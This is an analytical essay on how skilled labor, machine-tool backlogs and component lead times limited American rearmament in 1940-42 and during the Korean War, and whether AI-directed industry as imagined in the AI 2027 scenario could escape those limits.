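# Skilled labor, machine tools and component lead times as limits on mobilization, and whether advanced AI would remove them

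## What a binding constraint is, and the scenario claim to be tested

Mobilization is a rapid, state-backed shift of an economy's workers, plant and materials to a military or strategic goal. Production usually lags behind money and contracts because factories need trained workers, parts that suppliers may take years to deliver, and machine tools, which are powered machines such as lathes, milling machines and grinders that shape metal precisely. The United States faced these delays when it began to rearm in 1940, and buyers of heavy electrical equipment face them today. The delays also matter for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Some forecasters expect that AI systems directing workers and robots could multiply industrial output within a year or two, faster than any wartime economy managed.

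### Fixed proportions

An input is a binding constraint when its shortage sets total output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. Suppose that a plant needs one machine, two machinists and one motor for each unit it makes in a month. If it has M machines and L machinists, and K motors arrive each month, then

monthly output = min(M, L/2, K)

where "min" means the smallest of the three numbers. Take 100 machines, 160 machinists and 120 motors. The machines would allow 100 units and the motors 120, but the machinists can make only 80, so the plant makes 80. Fifty more machines would leave output at 80. Forty more machinists would raise it to 100, and then the machines bind, so that further hiring does nothing until more machines arrive. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who used fixed proportions to describe how industries supply one another.

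Real plants can change the proportions in which they use their inputs. A manager can run a second shift, which gets more from each machine but takes a second set of machinists. A manager can also use dilution, splitting a skilled job into simple tasks that newly trained workers can do. Engineers can redesign the product around a motor that is easier to buy. AI could also change the proportions. Unlimited planning and engineering advice, treated as one more input, adds nothing to a plant that is short of machinists. But if the advice lets one machinist do what used to take two, the plant's 160 machinists are enough for 160 units. Output then rises from 80 to 100, the most the machines can make, a gain of only 25% even though each unit needs half as much skilled labor.

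### Queue time, making time and capacity-building time

An item's lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving it. It consists of queue time, when the order waits behind earlier orders, and making time, when the supplier designs, produces and tests the item. Capacity-building time, which is separate from lead time, is the time a supplier needs to add plant, equipment and trained staff so that it can make more items each year.

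In a steady state, new orders come in as fast as finished machines go out, so the backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) stays level. Lead time then equals the backlog divided by yearly deliveries, which is a case of Little's law in queueing theory. A maker with a backlog of 300 machines that delivers 100 a year has a lead time of three years. If it raises output by 25%, to 125 a year, the lead time falls to 2.4 years. If customers instead order 150 a year while the maker still delivers 100, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After two years it stands at 400, and a new customer has to wait four years.

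If making one machine takes nine months, about 75 of the 300 machines on order are in production and 225 have not been started, so queue time is two and a quarter years. A better production method that cut the nine months to five would not shorten a new customer's three-year wait if every machine still had to pass through one test bay that handles 100 a year. Deliveries per year have to rise before the line gets shorter. A government can put its own orders at the front, but this doesn't raise total output. If it does so for 50 machines, it gets them early and everyone behind them waits six months longer.

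Expanding output also takes time. The figure of 2.4 years assumes that output rises at once. If the expansion takes two years, the maker delivers 200 machines in the meantime and needs another 0.8 years for the remaining 100, so a machine ordered today arrives after 2.8 years. The 25% expansion then saves that customer about ten weeks.

Higher prices clear some shortages quickly. If warehouses hold steel bar, or a factory has idle machines and workers willing to do overtime, a higher price brings out more supply within weeks. Some buyers also drop out or find a substitute. But when every qualified worker already has a job and every machine already runs day and night, a higher price mostly determines who gets the existing output, as when one shipyard raises its wages and takes welders from another. Producing more then requires new capacity, which can mean years of training for a skilled trade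 or a new plant for a heavy component, and that plant may itself need machines with long waiting lists.

Producers also have to believe that the high price will last. A firm that needs ten years of sales to pay for a new plant has little reason to build for a boom it expects to end in three. Governments can take over that risk by paying for the plant or guaranteeing purchases. This gets construction started sooner, but does much less to shorten construction or the training that follows.

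### The industrial claim in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of the fast claim. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans in every field. The scenario has two endings, and the industrial passage is in the one where the United States and China keep racing each other.

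In mid-2028 of that ending, both countries set up special economic zones, areas where the government waives red tape so that factories and laboratories can go up quickly. AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay. The American system, Agent-5, directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, "instructing humans in every detail of factory construction". Some of the new capacity makes weapons and some makes consumer goods, but most of it goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month. (The only near equivalent today is tiny: Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in all of 2025, though the scenario's million covers a variety of designs.)

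*AI 2027* estimates that the zones' output would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves. It puts the doubling time of the modern human economy at about twenty years, and says a few fast-developing countries have doubled theirs in under ten. It bases the one-year estimate partly on today's car factories, which need less than a year to turn out cars that together weigh about as much as the factory itself. In the scenario, economic growth accelerates within a few years by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about thirty, which would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to seven or eight months. *AI 2027* presents these numbers as guesses, and compares the exercise to asking the inventors of the steam engine how productive a car factory would be.

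The scenario's model for the start of the process is the Second World War, when the United States and other countries turned car factories over to planes and tanks, and redirected raw materials and transport to match. In the scenario, the conversion is similar but faster, because superintelligences manage it. Existing factories convert to making robots, the robots help build better factories, and those factories make better robots.

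Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, put the comparison in years in an Astral Codex Ten post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. His main example is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built at the government's request. Three years later, it was finishing a bomber every hour. The argument is that if officials in the 1940s could convert an economy in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander was skeptical of this step, but admitted he had only "vague heuristics" to set against his co-authors' research.

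Alexander attributes Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money, nearly unlimited government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. A superintelligence would bring the talent and could plausibly attract the money and support. Alexander argues that an AI company could buy the factories, and he noted in 2025 that OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. But buying Ford would not give the country any more machines or workers than it already had. Conversion works well to the extent that the existing equipment and skills suit the new product. Otherwise, somebody has to build new machines and train people to use them. The doubtful part of the claim is that AI management could do that work in a third of the time it took during the war.

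In the scenario, the zones are expected to double in less than a year because they can trade. A young robot economy can buy ore and motors from the human economy around it instead of producing them itself. It needs its own raw materials and energy only once it has grown as large as that economy, and by then, in the scenario, it has built mining equipment and solar panels in preparation. For the small plant described earlier, this means buying motors whenever they are the scarce input. Trade helps when outside suppliers have stock or spare capacity. But if a supplier already has three years of orders, the zone has to wait or pay to move ahead of other customers, and the supplier still delivers 100 a year.

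### How the authors have changed their dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates several times, first later and then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the launch that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028 for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up AI research. At the end of 2025 the group rebuilt its forecasting model, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had.

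Evidence from 2026 moved the forecast dates earlier again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast, but in it superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not intervened.

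The largest change in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. In their reading, AI is now speeding up AI research by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

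These dates are for mental work, and the modeling behind them has little to do with factories. In the August 2026 update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead notes that the model leaves out automated hardware research and any unprecedented speedup in making computing equipment. Eli Lifland makes a personal adjustment for automated hardware production and wider economic automation. There is also little sign that the group has become more cautious about industry. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, GDP could double every year even under the slowdown he recommends. An earlier date for superintelligence brings forward the start of the industrial build-up, but it is not evidence that the build-up would take a year.

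### What waiving permits can do

The special economic zones are meant to deal with a legal delay. Waiving a permit removes the wait for it but does not supply parts or skills. How much time the waiver saves depends on what else the builder is waiting for. Suppose a factory site needs a permit that takes 18 months and a transformer that takes three years to arrive. If the builder orders the transformer on the first day, the two waits overlap and waiving the permit saves nothing. If the bank will not pay for the transformer until the permit is granted, the project takes four and a half years, and the waiver cuts it to three.

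Alexander expects the first stage to use existing car factories in ordinary cities, staffed by human workers, with perhaps a few blocks of Detroit as a small zone. Large zones on empty land would come later. The waiver would exempt a factory built there from the usual rules, but the firms that make its transformers and gearboxes would still need permits to expand their own plants unless the government exempted them too.

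## Machine tools in the American rearmament of 1940 to 1942

A factory built in 1940 to make guns or aircraft engines needed machine tools before it could produce anything, and waiving permits could not supply them. The parts for these products began as rough castings, forgings or metal bars, and machinists had to cut them to within thousandths of an inch of the dimensions on the drawing. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting tool to make round parts such as shafts. A milling machine moves the workpiece past a spinning toothed cutter to make flat faces and slots. A boring mill widens and trues holes, and a vertical boring mill holds heavy pieces on a rotating table. A grinder removes the last thin layer with an abrasive wheel when parts have to fit closely.

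A plant needed the right mix of these machines. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), a Senate Select Committee on Small Business report on a later shortage, describes more than 300 types, priced from $500 to over $100,000. Some were smaller than a desk and others weighed hundreds of tons. One type usually can't do another's work, so a plant with nine-tenths of its tools could still be unable to start production.

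Builders made machine tools with machine tools. They turned spindles on lathes, milled slides and ground bearing surfaces, so a builder that wanted to expand needed more of the product its customers were waiting for. Suppose that a builder with 100 machines makes 100 machines a year. If it keeps 20 of the first year's output for its own plant, customers get 80 instead of 100, so a government that cares only about the next twelve months should not let its toolmakers expand. In the second year the builder can make 120, provided that it finds people to run the new machines. After two years customers have received 200 machines, the same number as without the expansion, and they come out ahead only in the third year.

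### A small industry and its order book

Most builders were small family firms. In 1940 Time put the industry at some 800 units, which together sold $100 million to $150 million of tools in a normal year. Another Time article that spring counted 350 plants and put sales in a big year at about $200 million, which carmakers might take in a month. Skilled workers built the machines largely by hand, so production was slow even without a backlog of orders. In the autumn of 1939, Time's *Bottlenecks* reported that some specialized tools took up to two years to build.

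European demand created a backlog of machine tool orders before the United States began to rearm. Exports normally took 20 to 25% of output, but in the spring of 1940 the best guess was that they took close to half. Niles-Bement-Pond, one of the biggest builders, had a backlog of $8.7 million, up 400% in a year, and several other firms told customers that they might wait a year or more. The industry enlarged its floor space by 30% during 1940, but orders grew faster. Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* estimated the year-end backlog at about a year of output at full capacity.

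The American program then added far more work. By April 1941, according to the speech *The Protection of Our Homes and Our Shores* (1941), the government had ordered practically all the equipment for 1.2 million men, and guns, tanks and planes for 800,000 more. British orders and Lend-Lease, the program of aid to allies, brought the total to about 28 billion hours of work, to be done in 27 months. That would occupy roughly six million people working 40 hours a week, many of whom could not start until their machines arrived.

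Contemporary totals for machine-tool output conflict, though the growth is plain in all of them.

| Year | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 1940 | $400 million | $450 million |
| 1941 | $775 million | $840 million |
| 1942 | $1.5 billion (forecast) | $1.54 billion |

William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who directed defense production, gave the $400 million figure in April 1941 in the Office for Emergency Management's official bulletin, *Defense* (1941). He put the rate at that time at $750 million a year. The builders' trade association supplied the totals of $450 million and $775 million in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, along with the forecast for 1942. The $840 million is from Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, published early in 1942. The totals may cover different classes of machine. On either count, output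 in 1941 was about four times that of 1939.

By December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, builders were delivering $100 million of tools a month. The War Production Board, which took over industrial mobilization in January 1942, then asked for $166 million a month, or about $2 billion over the year. The industry delivered $1.54 billion in 1942, according to testimony to the Senate committee ten years later. This was nearly a quarter below the target, although the industry had almost doubled its output again.

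Between 1939 and 1941 payrolls rose from 43,000 to 110,000 workers, and deliveries per worker rose some 60%, from about $4,700 to $7,600. Higher prices and parts made by subcontractors' own workers probably account for some of this gain. Much of the rest came from longer hours.

### Extra shifts and Roosevelt's letter

Running existing machines for longer was the quickest remedy because it needed no new equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1941) surveyed 587 defense plants in March 1941, at the request of the Office of Production Management (OPM), the agency Knudsen directed. Of the 109 machine-tool plants, only 30 ran three shifts, while 70 ran two and nine ran one. The later shifts were also thinly staffed. Of 72,333 wage earners, 72% worked the first shift, 23% the second and 5% the third. These figures do not support Time's spring 1940 article, which described nearly all machine-tool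 plants as working around the clock.

The Bureau attributed this to the difficulty of finding skilled workers. Plants instead asked their existing workers to stay longer. Nearly all of them worked overtime, averaging more than 12 hours a week and as much as 20 to 25 hours in many of the two-shift plants. On Saturday 88% of the workforce came in, and on Sunday 4%.

These figures give a rough estimate of idle capacity. If each first-shift worker represents one work position and everyone worked 52 hours a week, the plants staffed their positions for about 43% of the week. Staffing them around the clock with the same 52-hour week would have taken about 95,000 more workers, which is more than the surveyed plants already employed. The usable idle capacity was smaller, because machines need repair and some jobs belong only to the day shift.

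Hiring and overtime brought gradual gains. Thirty-nine machine-tool plants also took part in a similar survey in December 1940. By March they had raised employment by 11% and average overtime from 10.6 to 13 hours a week. With a basic week of 40 hours, that comes to about 17% more labor in three months.

In a letter of 30 April 1941, President Roosevelt called for defense production 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Knudsen responded by drafting an appeal to toolmakers to adopt three shifts and a seven-day week at once, according to the news story *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941). But the story also reports that some draft boards were conscripting men whom defense officials wanted on the production line, and that the law forbade exempting a whole occupation.

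The earlier letter did not get the machines running around the clock. Early in 1942 James Forrestal, the Under Secretary of the Navy, wrote to Roosevelt's assistant Harry Hopkins about the new war program. His memorandum, *The Under Secretary of the Navy (Forrestal) to the Presidents Special Assistant*, argued that the country had to double the tool output of 1941. Only the most intensive use of toolmaking plants could achieve this, and he did not think the plants were being used that intensively.

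### Priorities, subcontractors and old machines

Until early 1941, machine tool builders assumed that they could supply both the arms program and carmakers, normally their biggest customers. The government had put a long list of tools under export control in December 1940. Time then reported that Edward Stettinius, the OPM's director of priorities, had restricted deliveries from 2 March 1941 to end the supply of tools for civilian goods. Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out the priorities system for tools, which allowed a machine meant for making the next year's car parts to go to an engine plant instead.

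Priorities for materials did more to raise output. Tool builders were competing with every arms maker for copper and steel. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) shows that by late 1941 machine tools had ratings in the A class, alongside military orders. The office's policy was also to refuse priority for a new tool, even for military work, if a suitable one already existed.

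Knudsen scolded machine-tool builders in 1940 for not subcontracting more work. A subcontractor with idle machines and its own staff can start without waiting for new equipment or workers, but much of a machine tool demands such precision that builders were wary of handing it over. According to the Senate committee's evidence, subcontractors' share of machine-tool output was smaller at the wartime peak in 1942 than early in 1952, when it was a little over 20%.

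It was easier to give weapons work to firms with existing machines than to order new ones, because this avoided both the queue for a new tool and the time needed to make it. As early as 1939, firms outside the arms industry were using their spare tools to make military parts. Borg-Warner, a supplier of car parts, was making 90% of the hydraulic and fuel pumps in American airplanes. R. Hoe, which made printing presses, had a large idle foundry and metalworking shop, so the government installed machinery there to make recoil mechanisms for guns.

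Warner & Swasey, a lathe builder in Cleveland, surveyed 251 companies in 1939 and counted 120,864 machine tools, of which 67.3% dated from before 1928. The older machines were slower than new ones and harder to keep accurate, but they were already in place. The War Production Board's *Plant Efficiency*, a pamphlet for smaller plants, had chapters on adapting old machines to new jobs and on getting the most out of machine tools. Adapting a machine usually meant designing new fixtures, which hold the part in position, and working out a new order of cuts. AI could speed up this engineering considerably, but a skilled mechanic would still have to make and install the fixtures.

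### Why builders feared expansion

Machine tools last a long time, so demand for them swings much more than demand for the goods they make. If a tool lasts 20 years, factories that want to keep their stock constant replace 5% of it each year. If they enlarge the stock by 10% within a year, they order new tools equal to 15% of it, and the builders' sales triple. Once the factories have the stock they want, orders fall back by two-thirds, even if every factory is busier than before. A life of 20 years is realistic, since American tax guidance in 1942 listed 20 years for a milling machine and 25 for a turret lathe.

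The war made the swing larger. Time's article on the 1942 forecast compared that year's output to ten normal years of production, and suggested that if the war ended in 1943 or 1944, toolmakers might have little to do until 1954. Most toolmakers had resisted pressure to expand in 1940, preferring to ration tools among their customers. They had little capital to spare, a new tax on excess profits would take part of any wartime gain, and they would be left with unused factories if the boom ended early.

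Pool orders dealt with this fear. Under a pool order, the government contracts for a batch of standard machines before any factory has asked for them, so the builder can buy materials and start production at once. Defense contractors then buy machines from the batch as they need them, and the government bears the loss on any left unsold. The United States used pool orders in the Second World War and again in the Korean War, when they came to more than $1 billion. In one of the later contracts, the builder was to receive 82.5% of the price of each unsold lathe.

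### How the wartime shortage ended

Total output of machine tools peaked in 1942, two years before aircraft production, which reached more than 96,000 planes in 1944. Tool output peaked earlier because factories needed the tools to expand, and once the new plants were equipped, they could keep making weapons with the same tools for the rest of the war. Individual builders reached their peaks at different times. Warner & Swasey made 80 machines a month in 1939 and 300 in mid-1941, and it peaked at 750 a month in mid-1943, when it was running a second plant.

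Machine tools took a long time to affect the fighting. According to *Tooling up for 44-54?*, the weapons in use in 1942 had left the factories about six months earlier. Those factories had opened in 1941, and their owners had ordered the tools in late 1940. On the same timetable, tools made during 1942 would produce weapons that saw action in late 1943 or 1944. A government that waited for weapons to run short before ordering tools would have been more than a year late.

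Better use of the machines also helped. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) compares the metalworking industries of Germany and the United States from 1929 to 1944, using new data on the number and types of machine tools installed in each. Ristuccia and Tooze found that the two countries used similar types of machine in different ratios and that neither was locked into one way of working, contrary to the familiar contrast between American mass production on special machines and flexible German craft production on general ones. By 1945 Germany had converged on the United States in equipment per worker and in the technologies it used.

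Investment in equipment contributed more to the growth of output in Germany than in the United States, where output rose faster than the stock of machines. In both countries, a substantial part of the armaments boom came from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labor and equipment do not explain. Ristuccia and Tooze argue that American industry could exploit these gains most fully because it escaped the war's worst disruption.

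This is the part of the wartime record that most favors the claim in *AI 2027*. If managers and engineers in the 1940s could get much more out of each machine through better methods, a superintelligence could presumably find such methods sooner. But the number of machines also grew greatly, and the gains took several years, as plants became more experienced at making the same product. The American figures don't show how much of the gain better planning could have delivered in the first year.

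### The shortage returns in the Korean War

The same industry faced another surge of orders after the Korean War began in June 1950. It shipped only about $25 million of machine tools that July, compared with an average of $128 million a month in 1942. By July 1951 the backlog equaled 23 months of output, so a typical new customer had to wait nearly two years.

The slump that the builders had feared in 1940 did arrive, and the government made it worse. After 1945 it sold off surplus machine tools at around 20 cents on the dollar, and let schools have production machinery for 5 cents or less. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business called this one of the gravest errors of the decade, because the sales took away the builders' normal market for years. When new orders came, firms had too few experienced people left. Warner & Swasey hired nearly 1,000 workers in the second half of 1950,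 but its 600 production workers were not enough to train them, and its measure of overall efficiency fell from 90 to 57.

Many of the surplus machines sat unused. One Florida manufacturer found a lathe, still in its crate, in a shed behind the local high school. The Des Moines University of Lawsonomy, whose students studied the writings of its founder, Alfred Lawson, had reportedly paid $4,480 for 62 machine tools that had cost the government $204,417. Its own records showed that it had since sold 36 tools for $152,500.

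Recovering such machines was cheap but yielded few. By mid-May 1952 officials had located 2,681 tools in schools and assigned 397 to defense work. A mission to Japan inspected about 26,000 machines in storage and listed roughly 150 American ones as acceptable. The Air Force alone wanted about 40,000 tools for delivery in 1952 and 1953. Keeping the whole surplus in 1945 would have eased the shortage of ordinary lathes and grinders, but it would have helped less with jet engines, which needed machines that nobody had designed during the previous war. New tools were also more complicated. A wartime vertical turret lathe made by the Bullard Company had just over 300 parts, and its successor had about 850.

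A few missing machines could stop production at the engine plants. Westinghouse needed 3,800 tools to make the Navy's J-40 jet engine. By March 1952 it had 2,000, and it could not start production without 400 of the 1,800 still missing. Buick needed 7,296 tools for full production of another jet engine and had received 1,140. It estimated that it could open a pilot line with just 125 more, but some of those had promised delivery dates as late as 1954. Buick's master mechanic called the company's priority rating "just a hunting license", because contractors with higher ratings kept taking the machines.

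Government decisions caused part of the delay. In January 1951 officials froze prices at recent levels. Because builders took six to twelve months to make a tool, many of those prices dated from before the Korean War, and firms were reluctant to expand at those prices until a new rule was issued in August. The armed services did not agree on a list of their most urgent programs until January 1952. Harold Boyer, who oversaw aircraft production, testified that when every program had the same priority, all of them were partly equipped and none delivered. Below the top group of programs, the Air Force, Navy and Army took turns claiming the next place on the list.

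A contract for 757 vertical turret lathes provides a rare record of how long bargaining and preparation each took. Bullard was to sell the lathes, and General Motors' Fisher Body division was to build them. Negotiations lasted from January to September 1951, mostly because the parties could not agree on a price. By the following February, according to the committee's sources, Fisher was within weeks of delivering its first machine. After eight months of bargaining, a maker of car bodies had needed about half a year to prepare to build precision lathes. A central planner with the authority to settle terms, like the one in *AI 2027*, could have saved most of those eight months. Conversion was expensive, however. Fisher's first lathes would have cost about $90,000 each, while Bullard sold its own for about $38,000. The government canceled the contract before Fisher delivered any, saying the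 Air Force no longer needed the machines.

Machine tool builders told the committee that comparing their record with the Second World War was unfair. By Pearl Harbor the industry had already been growing for two years on European orders, and it needed about three years in all to raise output to more than ten times its prewar average. That head start also qualifies the comparison that Scott Alexander's co-authors draw with Willow Run, because Ford's three years at the bomber plant do not include the time toolmakers had already spent enlarging their own shops.

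Production rose quickly once the government had raised price ceilings, given builders priority for materials and placed pool orders. Monthly shipments went from about $48 million in July 1951 to $86 million in January 1952. The backlog fell from 23 months of output to 17, but only because output was higher. Judging by these figures, its dollar value grew by about a third, because new orders still exceeded deliveries. In March 1952 deliveries exceeded new orders for the first time since the war began. By then the Air Force had cut its requirement for aircraft engines from 2,400 a month to 800 and moved the year of peak production from 1953 to 1955, partly because the tools for the original program did not exist.

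## Machinists and toolmakers in 1940 to 1942

New lathes and milling machines needed workers who could set them up and run them. The Bureau of Employment Security's *Vocational Training For Defense* reports that when defense orders arrived in the summer of 1940, some towns ran out of certain kinds of metalworkers almost immediately, despite heavy unemployment. Nationally, 7.6 million Americans, about one in seven of the labor force, had been out of work or on government relief projects that March, according to census figures in Joiner and Welner's *Employment of Women in War Production* (1942).

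### The trades in short supply

An all-round machinist could make a part from a drawing and a rough piece of metal, using whatever machines the part needed and choosing the cutters, the speeds and the order of the cuts. Tool and die makers used the same machines to make equipment for other workers. They made cutting tools, gauges for checking parts, and dies, the shaped blocks with which a press stamps or forges metal. They also made fixtures, which hold a part in place, and jigs, which hold a part and guide the cutting tool. Tool designers worked out how this equipment would hold and cut each part and drew the plans, though in some plants the toolmakers did some of the design work.

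Toolmaking took years to learn. *The Mobility of Tool and Die Makers* (Swerdloff and Bluestone, 1952) reported a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of 1,712 toolmakers from 315 plants in seven cities, interviewed in early 1951 about their work histories since January 1940. Two-thirds had served an apprenticeship, usually of four years. Most of the others had picked up the trade while running machines in a toolroom or machine shop, which generally took longer. More than half of this group needed at least five years, and 87 men needed ten or more.

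The defense program drew most heavily on industries that had lost their workers during the Depression. Machine-tool builders had worked far below capacity since the late 1920s, except in 1937. The shipyards had had little work for years, and hardly anyone made guns or shells. Skilled people had moved into other occupations, and firms had trained few newcomers. Immigration had also slowed. Among the toolmakers in the 1951 survey, nearly half of those aged 45 or over were foreign-born, compared with less than a tenth of the younger ones.

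In April 1940 the public employment offices inventoried their registered job seekers. Clague's *Labor Supply and the Defense Program* gives early results for 43 states. Of 4.1 million job seekers, about 50,000 were machinists or had machine-shop experience. Only 5,900, or about one in 700, were tool and die makers. About 42% of the skilled toolmakers were 45 or older, when many employers set age limits. The count left out unregistered job seekers and could miss skilled workers who had taken lesser jobs, so the true reserve was somewhat larger.

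Defense plants soon needed far more people than this. In May 1941, 10,000 employers in 26 defense industries told the employment services that they would need at least 478,000 more workers, including 28,000 machinists and 10,500 operators of engine lathes, the standard general-purpose type. Some employers had already become less selective. Time reported that a manufacturer in Indianapolis had hired an 89-year-old toolmaker, and that another in Cincinnati had hired a boring-mill operator whom the employment office had never known to stay sober for more than four days in a row.

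### Training, deferments and the hiring of women

Congress voted $15 million in June 1940 for short summer courses at public vocational schools. The courses were for unemployed workers who needed to refresh their skills and employed workers who could move up to harder jobs. Congress added $60.5 million in October, extending the program to engineers and young people, and more than $100 million in July 1941. Courses for the unemployed usually ran for 8 to 12 weeks and had 400,000 enrollments in the first year. Classes for employed workers had another 460,000. Machine-shop work was the largest subject.

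Schools in New York and several other cities ran these classes around the clock. Time's *Night Shift in U.S. Defence* describes a Brooklyn class that started at 10:30 p.m. and handed its machines to the next group at 5 a.m. Training machines were scarce too, and a night shift let schools teach more people without taking machines from factories.

The supply of experienced but rusty workers dwindled within a year. In September 1940, employment offices chose 35% of the people they referred to the courses because of previous experience and 38% because of aptitude. By June 1941, the shares were 20% and 59%. According to the Bureau of Employment Security, aptitude meant little more than a leaning toward the work. Ten weeks of training could not turn such people into machinists. The bureau wrote that in many cases a graduate was "only less green than the greenest hand in the shop", though employers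 still valued the head start. Others left the courses able to do simple welding, riveting or sheet-metal jobs.

In some cities more than half of the trainees found no job after their courses, because they had learned the wrong work or lived in the wrong place. Connecticut avoided this by surveying vacancies first and training people for those jobs. Its first class, in Hartford, lasted five weeks, and all 53 students finished it and found work. Elsewhere many employers refused to hire trainees from racial minorities, so schools offered them fewer courses. In Baltimore and South Carolina the courses ran short of students, because people could start a paid job at once instead of studying for weeks without an income.

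Firms also took on more apprentices. By mid-1941 there were 51,000 in programs that met federal standards, up 30% in six months. But someone who began a four-year apprenticeship that summer would not finish until the summer of 1945.

The draft threatened to take skilled workers from plants, and deferments had to go to individuals rather than to whole trades. Swerdloff and Bluestone conclude that toolmaking lost relatively few people to the armed forces. Only about 17% of the toolmakers in the 1951 survey had served in the Second World War, and half of these had learned the trade after coming home. Many toolmakers were too old for the draft or had children, and others received deferments for their work. The rest of the factory workforce had less protection. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, collected records of 11,575 war contractors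 and found that the draft took an average of 23% of a firm's workers. From December 1942, contractors had to send the government a schedule naming a replacement for each drafted worker and estimating how long the replacement would need to become fully productive.

Employers were slow to hire women while men were available. Between July 1941 and February 1942, women made up less than 5% of those in courses for the unemployed and less than 1% of those in the supplementary classes. In October and November 1941, the public employment offices placed their first women as engine-lathe operators, 37 in all. Joiner and Welner describe a January 1942 survey in which 10,700 war plants expected to hire 676,000 people by the end of June. For more than two-thirds of these openings, the employers did not intend to consider women. Among makers of metalworking machinery, the share was 77%.

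There was little physical reason for this. Government analysts studied 1,859 occupations in war industries and found that in almost 80% of them, neither the strength required nor the working conditions were a real barrier to women. Skill was a more serious limit, because few women had been able to learn a metalworking trade. But 60% of the openings expected in the first half of 1942 needed six months of training or less, and only 15% needed more than two years. Women could quickly fill the jobs that needed little training, and employers could create more of these jobs by dividing up skilled work.

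### Dilution in a machine shop

In February 1942 Colonel Frank McSherry, who was in charge of labor supply and training at the War Production Board, gave trade editors an example of dilution. His talk is in the Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). A tire company with a contract for anti-aircraft gun mounts, which contained a complicated gear mechanism, could not find enough machinists and toolmakers. It trained young men for six to eight weeks to run a single machine, such as a lathe or milling machine. The shop eventually had 10 to 12 of these operators for each toolmaker, and McSherry said output rose almost in proportion to the number of people employed.

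McSherry did not describe how the company divided the work, but a single part can illustrate the usual method. Suppose a plant has to machine gear housings from rough castings, and each housing needs several flat faces and a pattern of holes. An all-round machinist would read the drawing, mark out the casting, clamp it to a milling machine and line it up. The machinist would then choose a cutter and a speed, take a trial cut, measure it and correct the setting, and later repeat much of this process at a drill press.

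Under dilution, skilled people make most of these decisions once for the whole batch. A tool designer plans the sequence of cuts and draws a fixture that holds every casting in the same position. A toolmaker builds the fixture, a drill jig whose hardened sleeves guide the drill to the right places, and a gauge that shows whether a finished hole is within the limits. A machine setter bolts the fixture to the milling machine, installs the cutter, and sets the speed and depth of cut. The trainee puts in a casting, tightens the clamp, starts the machine, takes out the part and checks it with the gauge. If a part fails, the trainee stops and calls the setter, who replaces a worn cutter or corrects the setting.

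The fixtures have to be ready before the trainee can do the job. A newcomer with eight weeks of training does not know how to line up an irregular casting without one, and an error of a few thousandths of an inch can ruin the part.

To see when dilution saves skilled labor, suppose an all-round machinist needs five hours to make each housing. Under dilution, designers and toolmakers first spend 800 hours on the equipment. Each housing then takes three hours of trainees' time, and a setter spends one hour for every ten hours the trainees work.

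| Housings | Skilled hours, all-round machinists | Skilled hours, dilution | Trainee hours, dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 830 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 3,800 | 30,000 |

For a batch of 100 housings, dilution uses more skilled labor than it saves. The break-even point is about 170, and at 10,000 the saving is more than 90%. Dilution therefore suited weapons that the services ordered in large numbers and did not keep redesigning, since a change to the part could make the fixtures useless.

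All 800 hours of work come before the first housing. Four people working 50 hours a week would need four weeks, and one person would need sixteen. If 200 of the hours are design work, an AI system that produced the drawings instantly would cut the four weeks to three, because the toolmakers' 600 hours would remain.

Dilution also required more machines. An all-round machinist moves between machines and leaves the others idle, but 30 single-machine operators on a shift need about 30 machines. For long runs, engineers often preferred a machine built for one operation, such as a drill press that makes every hole in the housing in one stroke. This left the operator fewer settings to get wrong. But someone had to design and build each of these machines, and toolbuilders already had a long backlog.

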